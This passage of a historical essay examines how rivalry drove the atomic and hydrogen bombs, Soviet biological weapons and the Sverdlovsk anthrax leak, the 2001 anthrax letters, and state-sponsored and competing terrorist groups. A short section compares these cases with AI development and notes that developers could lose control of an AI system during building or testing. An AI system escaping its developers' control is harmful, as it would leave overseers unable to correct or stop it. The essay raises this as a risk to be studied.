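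That fear did affect the pace. Nautilus reports that Compton and Oppenheimer felt they had to press ahead because German scientists might be working on a bomb, while also trying to quantify the danger. Theorists could check the physics while everyone else kept working, so the precaution barely delayed the project. The case therefore doesn't show what they would have done if the check had required a year's pause.

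### Why Rotblat left and the others stayed

The threat of a German bomb was largely imaginary. McGeorge Bundy, a former White House national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that "false fear" of what Hitler might be doing had spurred President Roosevelt to give the American bomb top priority.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, explained in a 1985 essay that he had joined the project only so that the Allies could threaten retaliation if Germany used a bomb (excerpted in Miller, 2005, *Leaving the Manhatten Project*). He never meant them to drop one, even on Germany. At Los Alamos he came to doubt that his work was justified, but he stayed because he thought the Germans might find a shortcut. He recalls in *Joseph Rotblat* that he resigned after learning, towards the end of 1944, that the Germans had given up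 on building a bomb long before. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* describes him as the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons.

Joseph Rotblat's colleagues continued working on the bomb. Galison and Bernstein found that almost no scientist challenged the bomb's development before Germany's defeat in May 1945, and that few opposed using it on Japan afterwards. In their view, the project had become self-sustaining, since it involved basic questions in physics and its leaders were already recommending bigger weapons for after the war. Rotblat later recalled that colleagues most often told him they stayed out of curiosity about whether the theory would work. Others hoped to end the war with Japan quickly, and some feared for their careers.

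Officials had also begun to think of the Soviet Union as a rival. At a meeting on 31 May 1945, James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, proposed that the United States continue research and production as fast as possible to stay ahead, while trying to improve relations with the Soviets. Those present, including Oppenheimer, Fermi and Compton, generally agreed.

Fear of Germany explains why the project started and why it hurried, but it can't explain why the scientists finished the bomb. The war with Japan continued, so the bomb still had a military use after the German threat ended. The strongest evidence that the rivalry mattered comes from Rotblat, who left the project when he learned that Germany was no longer trying to build a bomb.

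### From the Soviet test to the advisers' report

The hydrogen bomb, or "Super", remained a low-priority research project until the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Los Alamos had not expected a Soviet test until 1952. Lewis Strauss was one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme. On 5 October he urged his colleagues to "stay ahead" by committing as much talent and money to the Super as the first atomic bomb had required.

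Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, physicists at Berkeley, made the case for the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super, to Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. They warned that the Soviet Union might already be ahead in developing it. They reasoned that the Soviets would struggle to match America's stock of ordinary atomic bombs and so had a strong incentive to concentrate on the Super. Edward Teller told Los Alamos that if the Soviets demonstrated one first, "our situation will be hopeless".

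The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, for an opinion on the hydrogen bomb, and eight of the nine met in Washington at the end of October. The General Advisory Committee (1949) put the chance of producing the weapon within five years at better than even, given a concerted effort. It would be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs, and adding cheap fuel could make it more powerful still. All eight opposed an all-out effort to build it, but they disagreed about whether to renounce it unconditionally.

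The majority of six, led by James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted the United States never to build the Super. They argued that the danger to humanity far outweighed any military advantage, that using it would mean slaughtering vast numbers of civilians, and that the radioactivity from even a few such bombs might do harm around the world. They wrote that an American programme would not deter the Soviets from building their own, and that if the Soviets used it, the United States could do comparable damage in return with its existing stockpile. They also argued that the United States could set an example by holding back.

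Fermi and Isidor Rabi, the minority, condemned the weapon just as strongly, but they made American restraint depend on Soviet restraint. They proposed that the president call the programme ethically wrong and invite other nations to pledge not to develop such weapons. The pledge would not need inspectors, because instruments would probably detect any test. Fermi and Rabi treated the contest as what Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma.

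The majority's hope that the Soviets would follow an American example was the weakest part of its case. Bundy writes that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave solid reasons for this hope. Galison and Bernstein write that the committee never explained why members who had supported slow work on the Super since 1947 turned against it just after the Soviet test. Oppenheimer had written on 21 October that it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon, and he later credited Conant with changing his mind.

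### "Can the Russians do it?"

Few people in the debate denied that the Soviet Union could eventually build a Super. In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949), a November memorandum to President Truman, all five commissioners assumed that the Soviets could probably build one in about the same time as the United States. They split three to two against proceeding at once. Gordon Dean, in the minority with Strauss, argued that renouncing the weapon would hand the Soviet Union a potential monopoly. Henry Smyth, in the majority, doubted that the Super would give the United States a military advantage even if the Soviets had it.

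Strauss and Smyth also argued in writing. Galison and Bernstein describe a sheet on which Strauss asked whether the Soviets could build the weapon and whether they might try, and Smyth answered yes to both. Strauss then asked whether America could risk being without it, and Smyth wrote, "I don't know." The two men agreed that the Soviets could build the weapon but drew different conclusions.

Military leaders did not share these doubts. In *The United States Military Position* (1949), the Joint Chiefs of Staff called sole Soviet possession of the hydrogen bomb "intolerable" and added that American restraint would not stop others from developing it. After listening to Oppenheimer, Secretary of State Dean Acheson asked how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm by example.

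Acheson, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, took their recommendation to Truman on 31 January 1950. The meeting lasted seven minutes. In the best-known account, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" When everyone nodded, he said there was no choice. Bundy warns that this account comes from Acheson's assistant, who probably heard it from Acheson. An article on the Oxford University Press blog quotes Truman as asking, "What the hell are we waiting for?" and reports that he had already decided.

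Bundy's chronology supports the second point. By 19 January Truman had told his staff that a new paper from the Joint Chiefs, which repeated their warning about sole Soviet possession of the hydrogen bomb, made good sense. The exchange at the meeting is therefore poor evidence of how he decided, but the documents he had found persuasive raised the same concern. His public announcement, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950, Truman Library), referred only to "any possible aggressor".

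### How far rivalry explains the decision

The Atomic Energy Commissioners had plainly warned Truman that perhaps ten hydrogen bombs might dangerously pollute the atmosphere, although they were still waiting for a firmer answer. Bundy reports, however, that Truman did not read the analysis behind the final recommendation. The rival was now the Soviet Union, which, unlike Germany in 1944, had a working nuclear programme.

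Before the Soviet test, the United States was studying the hydrogen bomb slowly. Within six months of the test, Truman had ordered work to go ahead, and in March 1950 he secretly called for an all-out effort. Without Soviet competition, research would probably have continued, but it is hard to see why anyone would have approved a crash programme.

Rivalry influenced some scientists' support for the hydrogen bomb less than others'. Teller had wanted the bomb since 1942, when Germany was the enemy, and he kept supporting it whatever the Soviets did. Lawrence objected to it on moral grounds in 1945 and then paid it little attention. He campaigned for it after the Soviet atomic test, which appears to have changed his mind.

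Domestic politics also mattered. McMahon warned Truman that a member of his committee would protest on the floor of Congress unless the president endorsed the project, and Republicans were already blaming the administration for the Communist victory in China. A poll taken around the time of the announcement found 73% in favour of the decision and 18% against, although about half of those asked would have preferred to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first. This pressure came partly from the rivalry, since politicians feared being accused of letting the Soviets win. Galison and Bernstein consider the decision virtually inevitable, given Truman's own inclinations, public and congressional opinion, and his respect for Acheson.

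### Would American restraint have made a difference?

Defenders of Truman's decision to develop the hydrogen bomb make a good case that the Soviet programme was already under way. Both countries had studied the weapon for years and gave it high priority in late 1949 and early 1950. Bundy found no sign that Stalin hesitated. Strauss believed Truman had acted just in time, because the first Soviet test involving fusion came less than a year after the first American hydrogen bomb test.

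Herbert York, a physicist who had directed an American weapons laboratory, disputes the conclusion in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975). He points out that the Soviet device of 1953 was not a true superbomb.

| Date | Country | Type of bomb | Explosive yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1952 | United States | Superbomb | 10 megatons |
| November 1952 | United States | Fission only | 0.5 megatons |
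| August 1953 | Soviet Union | Partly fusion | A few hundred kilotons |
| March 1954 | United States | Superbomb, readily adaptable for aircraft | 15 megatons |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | Superbomb | A few megatons |

York then imagines that the United States had held off on the superbomb until the Soviet test of August 1953. In his worst plausible case, the Soviets still test a superbomb in November 1955 and the Americans test theirs between September 1955 and April 1956. He argues that a gap of a few months would have mattered little, because building a usable arsenal takes years and the United States already had a large stock of fission bombs. He thinks the Soviets would more likely have taken until 1957 or 1958, since they would not have had the 1952 American test to spur them or its fallout to study. The best outcome would have been a delay long enough for later leaders to negotiate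 the weapon away, but he thinks the chance of that was much less than even.

Bundy accepts York's technical argument but thinks any president who had held back alone would have suffered severe political damage if the Soviets had then appeared to pull ahead. He believes Truman chose correctly between the two options he was given, but complains that nobody developed a third, a mutual ban on tests like the one Fermi and Rabi had suggested. There is no evidence that Acheson ever studied it. Bundy doesn't claim that Stalin would have agreed to a ban.

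The Soviet programme makes it unlikely that American restraint alone would have stopped Stalin, but its existence doesn't show that waiting would have left the United States defenceless. Nor does it show whether a joint ban would have worked, because neither government proposed one. York's more hopeful case is also uncertain, since it depends on how much Soviet designers needed the American test.

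### Where the comparison with AI fails

Calls for an AI Manhattan Project invite comparison with these decisions, but developers could lose control of an AI system while building or testing it, without anyone having decided to cause harm. The main risk of the hydrogen bomb lay in its use, so Truman could approve its development and still hope that no leader would ever order its use.

The question of whether a nuclear test could ignite the atmosphere is a closer parallel to AI development, because a single test might have destroyed everything regardless of what the scientists intended. But the scientists could answer it by using known physical laws to compare two quantities of energy. AI developers have no equivalent way to calculate whether a new system will stay under control.

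A pledge would also be harder to verify for AI. Fermi and Rabi could propose one without inspectors because other countries could detect a superbomb test from abroad. Training and testing an AI model inside a data centre produces no explosion or fallout for a rival's instruments to pick up.

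## State biological weapons programmes and what escaped from them

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, a pledge much like the one Fermi and Rabi had proposed for the hydrogen bomb. The convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling germs as weapons, but it has no inspectors. Unlike a hydrogen bomb test, work in a germ laboratory gives off no signal that other countries could detect. The Soviet Union secretly violated the treaty until its own collapse.

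### A ban that nobody could check

President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, and the United States then destroyed its stocks. Britain proposed a treaty that would have banned research and allowed inspectors to visit suspect sites. Leitenberg, who co-wrote the main history of the Soviet programme, told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) that American and Soviet negotiators had removed both provisions.

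Inspection would have been difficult in any case. GAO's *Biological Weapons* (2000), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, explains that the equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons. An inspector might find the machines and still not know what they were for. The Americans had already given up weapons they considered of little military use, so they probably thought they had little to lose from a ban without inspections. Soviet leaders had a weapons programme to hide, and the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved a huge expansion of it at the end of 1971, a few months before the signing.

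Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 Soviet research and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Some belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and others to Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug company. Ken Alibek, a former deputy chief of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, put the workforce at 60,000 by the late 1980s. At least seven or eight plants were ready to begin mass production if a major war with the United States seemed likely.

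Without inspections, the United States also had no accepted way to prove that it had ended its biological weapons programme. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories that were about to become cancer research centres. He complained that the visit was superficial, and a reporter at his press conference wondered whether the Soviet delegation still suspected secret work.

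### Did Soviet leaders believe the Americans were cheating?

Leitenberg and his co-author, Raymond Zilinskas, interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists, all of whom had been required to attend KGB briefings. Officers told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same. Some thought this was a crude appeal to patriotism.

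Soviet military planners may have believed that the American biological weapons programme was still running, because they depended on state newspapers and on what the intelligence services chose to give them. The heads of those services probably knew it had closed, since Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, argues that they would have seen raw intelligence showing this. He adds that military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to win money for new weapons. The Soviet government had also been inventing stories about American germ warfare since 1949, so the planners' briefings may have been invented too.

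American agencies encouraged the false Soviet belief that the United States still had an offensive biological weapons programme. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence misleading information about American weapons research. After Nixon announced the end of the offensive programme, they used a double agent to suggest that it was continuing in secret. The White House and the CIA learned of the deception only in early 1971, and it stopped by the middle of the year.

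The two historians have not been entirely consistent about the effect. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their 2012 book, reports their view that this "horrendous mistake" may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that, judging by his interviews with Soviet officials and scientists, it had not affected the decision. The messages ended only months before the Central Committee gave its approval, so they could have had some influence. The party documents Leitenberg obtained never mention the messages, but those documents date from 1986 to 1992.

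Even a sincere belief that the Americans were cheating may not have been decisive, because several people wanted the programme for other reasons. The chemist Yuri Ovchinnikov advised the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, on science. He wanted money for modern biology, in which the Soviet Union had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics. Zilinskas thinks Ovchinnikov won support by warning that the Pentagon would probably use genetic engineering to make weapons. In one possibly apocryphal story, he said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

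General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military side, had to defend the programme against officers who thought it produced little and that nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. A secret American effort would also have helped him argue for the programme. Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, left most military decisions to the generals.

The Soviet Union also had a rival in China, whose troops it had fought on their shared border in 1969. Many of the scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed believed the weapons were meant for China. The Soviet delivery systems could reach Alaska but no other part of the continental United States.

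The Soviet programme grew after the United States dropped out of the contest, much as work on the atomic bomb had continued after Germany dropped out. Soviet intelligence never found a secret American programme in the following two decades, yet the Soviet one continued. The wider military rivalry therefore explains the programme better than fear of American germ weapons does. Soviet generals tried to match any new Western technology and hoped to surprise their enemies with one of their own. Without that rivalry, Ovchinnikov could hardly have presented biology as a matter of national defence. This account is still a reconstruction, because the Soviet records of the decision remain secret and the scientists who gave interviews were not senior enough to have seen them.

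### The Sverdlovsk release

Soviet officials had long known that this research could endanger a city. In 1937 a scientist from the programme's main institute accidentally infected himself and then travelled to Moscow, where he and two others died. The government moved the institute to an island in a lake. Four decades later, however, a military laboratory called Compound 19 was working with anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people.

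Anthrax escaped from the compound on 2 April 1979. Alibek told the American television programme Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the military did not warn the city's health authorities, who might have saved more lives if they had known they were dealing with anthrax. At least 14 people had died by the time laboratory tests confirmed anthrax on 11 April, and the outbreak eventually killed at least 66.

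A Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt printed the first rumours that October, and the United States soon accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In an article titled "A Germ of Lying", the state news agency TASS called the accusation part of a plan to speed up the arms race (Wampler and Blanton, 2001, *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*). In 1988 Soviet doctors presented the meat story to American scientists, with details of 96 cases and 64 deaths.

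Many outsiders found the Soviet explanation believable. The CIA had asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to examine its evidence, and he doubted its sources. In 1989 he told the Senate that the evidence favoured the Soviet explanation. The Reagan administration had also accused Soviet allies of using a poison known as "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and investigators including Meselson had found the charge unsubstantiated. Other countries had no right to inspect, so they struggled to tell which accusations were true.

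The argument ended only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, who had been party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, said the KGB had admitted that military work caused it. Meselson was able to visit the city that June and again in 1993 with a team that included the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin.

The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team started with a government list of 68 dead, drawn up to compensate their families. It checked the names against gravestones and local pathologists' autopsy notes. Relatives and friends described where the victims had lived and worked, which helped the team map where 66 patients, including some survivors, had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty of these probable locations were in a narrow strip that ran about 4 kilometres from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city.

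Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended army reserve classes inside the strip, starting on 2 April. Airport records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day but seldom during the rest of the month. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres from the compound. Contaminated meat would not explain why the cases lay along the wind's path. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) concluded that the anthrax had come through the air from the military site.

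They did not establish what the laboratory had been doing or what had gone wrong. Meselson's team estimated that very little material had escaped, which would be compatible with the defensive research the treaty permits. American intelligence analysts thought the release must have been far larger, and Alibek said the site made anthrax on an industrial scale. Alibek was a senior insider, but Western inspectors have never been able to check his account of the filter at the site.

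The leak happened because someone forgot a filter, not because of rivalry, but rivalry helps to explain why the weapons laboratory existed and why the military kept quiet about the leak. The Soviet government's later decision to continue anthrax production at a new plant in Kazakhstan is more revealing, because by then it could no longer doubt the risk to its own citizens.

Soviet leaders continued to conceal the programme after a senior Soviet scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described it. Documents released with the National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show that they debated the cover-up and chose to maintain it. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme and repeatedly denied it to President Bush and Margaret Thatcher. In September 1992 Russia agreed to let American and British officials visit its military laboratories,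 but talks on how to arrange the visits had failed by 1996. Three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

### Weapons scientists without wages

The end of the Soviet Union left thousands of weapons specialists poor and idle. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes Western governments' fear that these specialists would sell their skills, or samples from their freezers, to hostile states and possibly to terrorists. If they had sold to terrorists, a Cold War weapons programme would have given a terrorist group the means to attack.

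An official at the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow told GAO that about 5,000 senior scientists could pose a serious risk, and that another 10,000 people had relevant skills. American officials reported that Iran and other countries had been trying harder to recruit them since 1997.

The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia had agreed in 1992 to set up the Moscow centre to pay former weapons scientists for peaceful research. Much of the money went straight into the scientists' own bank accounts. Between 1994 and 1999 the United States allocated about $20 million to such projects in biology, which supported more than 2,200 former bioweapons staff, including at least 745 senior scientists. American officials credited the projects with keeping Iran out of more than 15 institutes. Alessi and Lehman (1998), in *Science in the Pursuit of Peace*, judged the centre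 a success because thousands of weapons scientists from all fields had stayed at home. A review by the National Academies concluded that the feared exodus had not happened and that the centre was probably part of the reason.

It is hard to say how large a part the American grants played in keeping scientists at home. By GAO's figures, the grants reached only about 15% of the senior scientists and a similar share of the whole group. If most of the others also stayed, family, language, loyalty or a lack of buyers must have kept many of them there. Nobody can compare them with a similar group that was offered no help.

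The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* reports that the programmes' joint projects also gave American officials routine access to former weapons laboratories, which the treaty had never done. But a critique from the Carnegie Endowment found that the programmes were not giving scientists lasting new careers, and GAO warned that the money could help maintain dangerous skills and buildings. Russian officials also used the programmes for propaganda, stepping up their false claims about American germ weapons after the United States paid to convert laboratories in former Soviet republics, according to CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland.

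Leitenberg concludes that "virtually no proliferation apparently took place" from the Soviet programme. That conclusion is uncertain, because a secret sale might never come to light and the military laboratories stayed closed to outsiders. There is no confirmed case of a terrorist group using the stocks or the experts, so rivalry explains why they existed much better than it explains any terrorist attack.

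### The 2001 anthrax letters

A few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, letters containing anthrax reached news organisations and two senators in the United States. Twenty-two people fell ill, and five of them died. The notes inside read as if Islamist extremists had written them. Investigators publicly treated Steven Hatfill, a former Army researcher, as a person of interest for years before they ruled him out.

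The Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) named Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at the Army's biological defence laboratory, as the sole culprit. He had died in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. The department alleged that he was mentally ill and that he feared the vaccine programme he had devoted his career to was about to end. It said the programme was "suddenly rejuvenated" after the attacks.

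The scientific part of the case was weaker than the department implied. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), which the FBI had requested, found that science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The genetic evidence was consistent with the anthrax having come from a flask in Ivins's charge but did not prove it. The committee took no position on his guilt and did not review the other evidence, such as his working hours and emails. The review also did not contradict the FBI's conclusion, as the Associated Press (2011) reported.

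If the FBI was right, the means for a deadly attack on civilians came from a government laboratory without anyone selling or smuggling anything. The laboratory existed to protect Americans from other people's biological weapons, so it held its stocks partly because of rivalry between states. The strain came from a cow that died in Texas in 1981, so the stocks were not left over from the old offensive programme. The alleged motive, a man's wish to rescue his own research, had nothing to do with a foreign rival. It also fits the usual meaning of terrorism poorly, because he would have been using the extremists' slogans as a disguise.

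The committee's report also describes possible evidence of a more direct connection with terrorists. Investigators had taken samples at an undisclosed overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly worked on anthrax. Some tests, but not all, found traces of the same strain, and nobody managed to grow live bacteria from the samples. The committee asked for a fuller review. Even a firm match would not have identified a supplier, because laboratories around the world had shared the strain.

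## Rivalry as a motive for terrorism: India and Pakistan, armed groups and lone attackers

Rivalry motivates some terrorists and some of the governments that help them. A state may arm militants to weaken its neighbour, a militant group may kill to win recruits from another group, and a lone gunman may try to outdo an earlier one. By contrast, if the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, the man who posted them had no foreign rival in mind.

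### Why a weaker state might back armed groups

India and Pakistan have fought over Kashmir, a Himalayan region that both claim, since they became independent in 1947. India has almost six times as many people and a much larger army. In 1971 it defeated Pakistan in a war that turned East Pakistan into Bangladesh. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

Suppose Pakistan's generals want to loosen India's hold on Kashmir. An invasion would probably fail and might end in nuclear war. Militants cost little, they tie down Indian troops, and Pakistan's government can deny having sent them. If India does nothing, the attacks may continue, but if it invades, it risks nuclear war over attacks it may be unable to prove Pakistan ordered. Nuclear weapons make a full-scale war less likely, which makes smaller attacks safer to attempt. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. The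 weaker side has more reason to exploit it because it can't expect to win a conventional war.

The Cipher Brief's *The Dangerous Escalation Dynamics of Terrorism* reports that Pakistan's military intelligence service, the ISI, sees armed groups as "strategic depth" against India, its larger neighbour. It adds that outsiders do not know exactly how much control the ISI has over some of these groups. Pakistan has lost control of others, including the Pakistani Taliban, which turned on the state. A government that arms militants therefore endangers its own citizens, and it would have less reason to take that risk without a stronger rival.

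Other states have behaved in similar ways. In *Rivalry and state support of non-state armed groups (NAGs), 1946-2001*, Maoz and Akça (2012) treat sponsorship as a calculated choice and ask when a state will support groups that attack its rival. Their data cover 175 armed groups and 83 states that supported them, according to a summary by PoliSciData. Rivalry made support more likely, especially when the sponsor disliked the status quo and could cope with retaliation. Pakistan meets both conditions, since it rejects the division of Kashmir and its nuclear weapons limit how India can retaliate. Rivalries in which states sponsored armed groups were also more likely to escalate.

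### The evidence from Mumbai

In November 2008, ten gunmen from Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan, killed 166 people in Mumbai over three days. Their targets included hotels, a railway station and a Jewish centre.

The most detailed public evidence of official help comes from a Pakistani-American who scouted the targets and later pleaded guilty in a federal court in Chicago. In 2011 he testified that an ISI officer, whom he knew as Major Iqbal, had given him money for the work and discussed targets with him. He also said he did not believe the ISI's top leaders had known about the plan. American prosecutors charged Major Iqbal under that name.

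Pakistan's government acknowledged in February 2009 that the plotters had done part of their planning on its territory, but it has always denied that the state took part.

The scout's testimony deserves some weight because he was an insider speaking under oath. But his plea agreement spared him the death penalty and extradition to India, so he had a strong reason to give prosecutors something valuable. If he told the truth, at least one ISI officer helped prepare the attack. That officer may have been following orders or acting with a few colleagues, or he may have been told only to keep Lashkar-e-Taiba on good terms with the ISI and gone further. Rivalry with India is the obvious reason for an ISI officer to help. The gunmen, however, belonged to a group with its own religious and territorial aims, and some of them might have attacked India without any state's encouragement.

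### The crisis of 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. E-International Relations' *How Terrorism Fuels Indo-Pakistani Rivalries* attributes the attack to a group called Kashmir Resistance, which has links to Lashkar-e-Taiba. India suspended its treaty with Pakistan on sharing the waters of the Indus, halted trade, expelled Pakistani diplomats and closed the main land crossing. Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, condemned the killings, denied any involvement and said Pakistan was itself a victim of terrorism. Pakistan expelled Indian diplomats in turn and closed its airspace to Indian airlines.

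On 7 May India fired missiles at what it called terrorist bases in Pakistan. Pakistan retaliated, and the two armies exchanged missiles, drones and artillery fire until a ceasefire on 10 May, as the Heritage Foundation's *Pakistan's Terror Challenge Isn't Just India's Problem* recounts.

Denying involvement gave Pakistan little protection. India struck even though it had published little evidence that Pakistani officials ordered the killings, because a government under attack decides for itself how much proof it needs. This makes sponsoring militants less attractive than the stability-instability paradox implies. It also means that, in a bitter enough rivalry, a few gunmen can start fighting between two nuclear-armed states even if neither government wanted the attack.

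### Do states with rivals suffer more terrorism?

India and Pakistan may be unusual, so political scientists have looked for the same pattern across many countries. Conrad (2011), in *Interstate Rivalry and Terrorism*, examined the number of transnational terrorist attacks in every country each year from 1975 to 2003. Transnational attacks involve more than one country, for example because the attackers crossed a border. Conrad argued that researchers cannot reliably identify the sponsors of terrorism but can look for indirect signs of sponsorship. If states use terrorists against their rivals, countries with rivals should suffer more attacks, and he found that they did.

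A national total of terrorist attacks doesn't show where the attackers came from. If a country had a hostile neighbour to the north and a violent group of exiles based in the south, the exiles' attacks would make rivalry look like a cause of terrorism even if the neighbour had nothing to do with them.

Findley, Piazza and Young (2012) studied terrorism between pairs of states. They used directed dyads, so attacks from Pakistan on India are a separate case from attacks from India on Pakistan. Rivalry between two states reliably predicted more terrorism between them and explained much of the variation across countries. The result held under several definitions of rivalry. Their paper, *Games Rivals Play*, uses India and Pakistan as an illustration.

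Other explanations of terrorism have done badly when tested on pairs of states instead of single countries, which makes this a demanding test. *Promise and Pitfalls of Terrorism Research* (Young and Findley, 2011) re-examined earlier country-level findings that transnational terrorism rises when a country limits its leader's power and falls when more citizens take part in politics. It found only weak support for both in 28,186 yearly observations of pairs of states.

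Even so, data on pairs of states cannot prove sponsorship. Young and Findley assigned each attack to a country of origin by the nationality of the terrorists. If a Pakistani bombs an Indian market, the attack counts as terrorism from Pakistan against India, whether the ISI paid him or the Pakistani police were trying to arrest him. Years of war and hostile propaganda could inspire him without any help from officials. Terrorism may also cause rivalry, since a wave of attacks can turn neighbours into rivals. The statistics show that terrorism tends to follow hostility between states, but evidence that a government chose it has to come from witnesses, documents or intercepted messages.

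### Armed groups that compete for supporters

Armed groups also have rivals, often other groups fighting for the same cause. They need recruits, money and shelter, usually from the same population. According to the theory of outbidding, which the political scientist Mia Bloom developed in 2005, they use violence to compete for that support.

In 2006, Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter named two conditions for outbidding: at least two groups are competing to lead the cause, and the public is unsure which of them represents it best. People can't easily tell whether a group's leaders are "zealots", who will fight to the end, or "sellouts", who will settle for a comfortable deal with the enemy. An attack that requires a large sacrifice from the group helps to show that its leaders are zealots. A suicide bombing is a particularly strong signal because the group gives up one of its own members.

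Bloom's account fits some well-known cases. Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement, adopted suicide bombing in the 1990s, after the older and larger Fatah had used more conventional attacks. The Tamil Tigers, who fought for a separate state in Sri Lanka, used suicide attacks while they had Tamil rivals and carried out fewer after defeating them. The Tamil case is more informative because the war with the government continued after the rivals were gone.

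Outbidding can also explain why groups persist with violence that does not help their cause. A massacre may attract the most committed recruits this year but turn the wider public against the movement for a decade. If each group gains recruits from its own atrocities but all of them lose public support as a result, they face a collective action problem much like the one that leads AI developers to cut corners on safety.

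### Why the tests of outbidding disagree

If outbidding drives terrorism, countries with more armed groups should have more of it. Findley and Young (2012) tested this in *More Combatant Groups, More Terror*, using worldwide data from 1970 to 2004. They found little evidence that outbidding increases suicide attacks and even less that it increases terrorism in general. They suspected that earlier writers had generalised too freely from a few cases.

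Conrad and Greene (2015) replied in *Competition, Differentiation, and the Severity of Terrorist Attacks* that a group that wants to stand out may gain more from one shocking attack than from ten ordinary ones, just as a company may do better with a distinctive product than with more of the usual kind. They considered the number of attacks the wrong measure, so they ranked targets by how shocking an attack on them would be and recorded the highest-ranked target that terrorists hit in each country each year from 1981 to 2004.

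| Worst target attacked that year | Country-years | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,361 | 44.7% |
| Infrastructure | 61 | 2.0% |
| Government, police, soldiers or rival groups | 359 | 11.8% |
| Civilians | 1,262 | 41.5% |

Each additional terrorist group multiplied the odds of a worse category by 2.08. If a country had an even chance of reaching a given category, one more group would raise that chance to about 68%. Methods were ranked on a similar scale, with property damage at the bottom, kidnapping in the middle, and bombings, armed assaults and assassinations at the top. Each additional group multiplied the odds of a worse method by 1.73.

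These figures probably overstate how much competition changes a group's behaviour. The scale's lowest grade is a year without terrorism, so part of the effect arises because countries with more terrorist groups are more likely to have some terrorism. When Conrad and Greene excluded the years without attacks, the increase in the odds of worse targets fell from 108% to 52%. Three quarters of the remaining years were already in the highest category.

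Recording only the worst attack of the year creates another problem. If every attack has a 30% chance of hitting civilians, however many groups there are, a country with one attack has a 30% chance of reaching the top category, and a country with five has an 83% chance. More groups could therefore make a country's worst attack more severe by carrying out more attacks, even if no group becomes more brutal. Conrad and Greene adjusted for each country's average number of attacks since 1970, but this doesn't fully remove the problem, because the number can jump in a particular year.

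They also followed individual political organisations in the Middle East and North Africa from 1980 to 2004, which comes closer to testing the theory. Each additional terrorist group was associated with about 8% higher odds that an organisation would use more severe violence, a much weaker link than the national figures suggest. The odds were about 2.6 times as high for organisations with support from a foreign state, and about 11 times as high for those whose own government used lethal violence against them. Government violence may not be the cause, since a government may well use more force against the groups that are already most violent. Still, for these organisations, relations with states seem to have mattered more than the number of competitors.

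The disagreement arises partly because groups respond to competition in different ways. Nemeth (2013) found that nationalist and religious groups attacked more when they faced competition, while left-wing groups attacked less. *The Terrorists Marketplace*, from the Modern War Institute, explains that an established group may also cut back in a crowded field because another attack would add little to its reputation. If three groups carry out ten attacks each and a fourth emerges, the original three might drop to eight each while the newcomer carries out ten. The total would rise from 30 to 34, but a researcher who followed only the original groups would see a decline.

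*Tug of War* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, 2025) models the contest between Hamas and Fatah. In the model, each group decides every month whether to attack, weighing the drawbacks against the effect on its popularity. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco fitted the model to attack records and Palestinian opinion surveys from 1994 to 2018, which let them estimate what each group would have done if it had never expected violence from the other.

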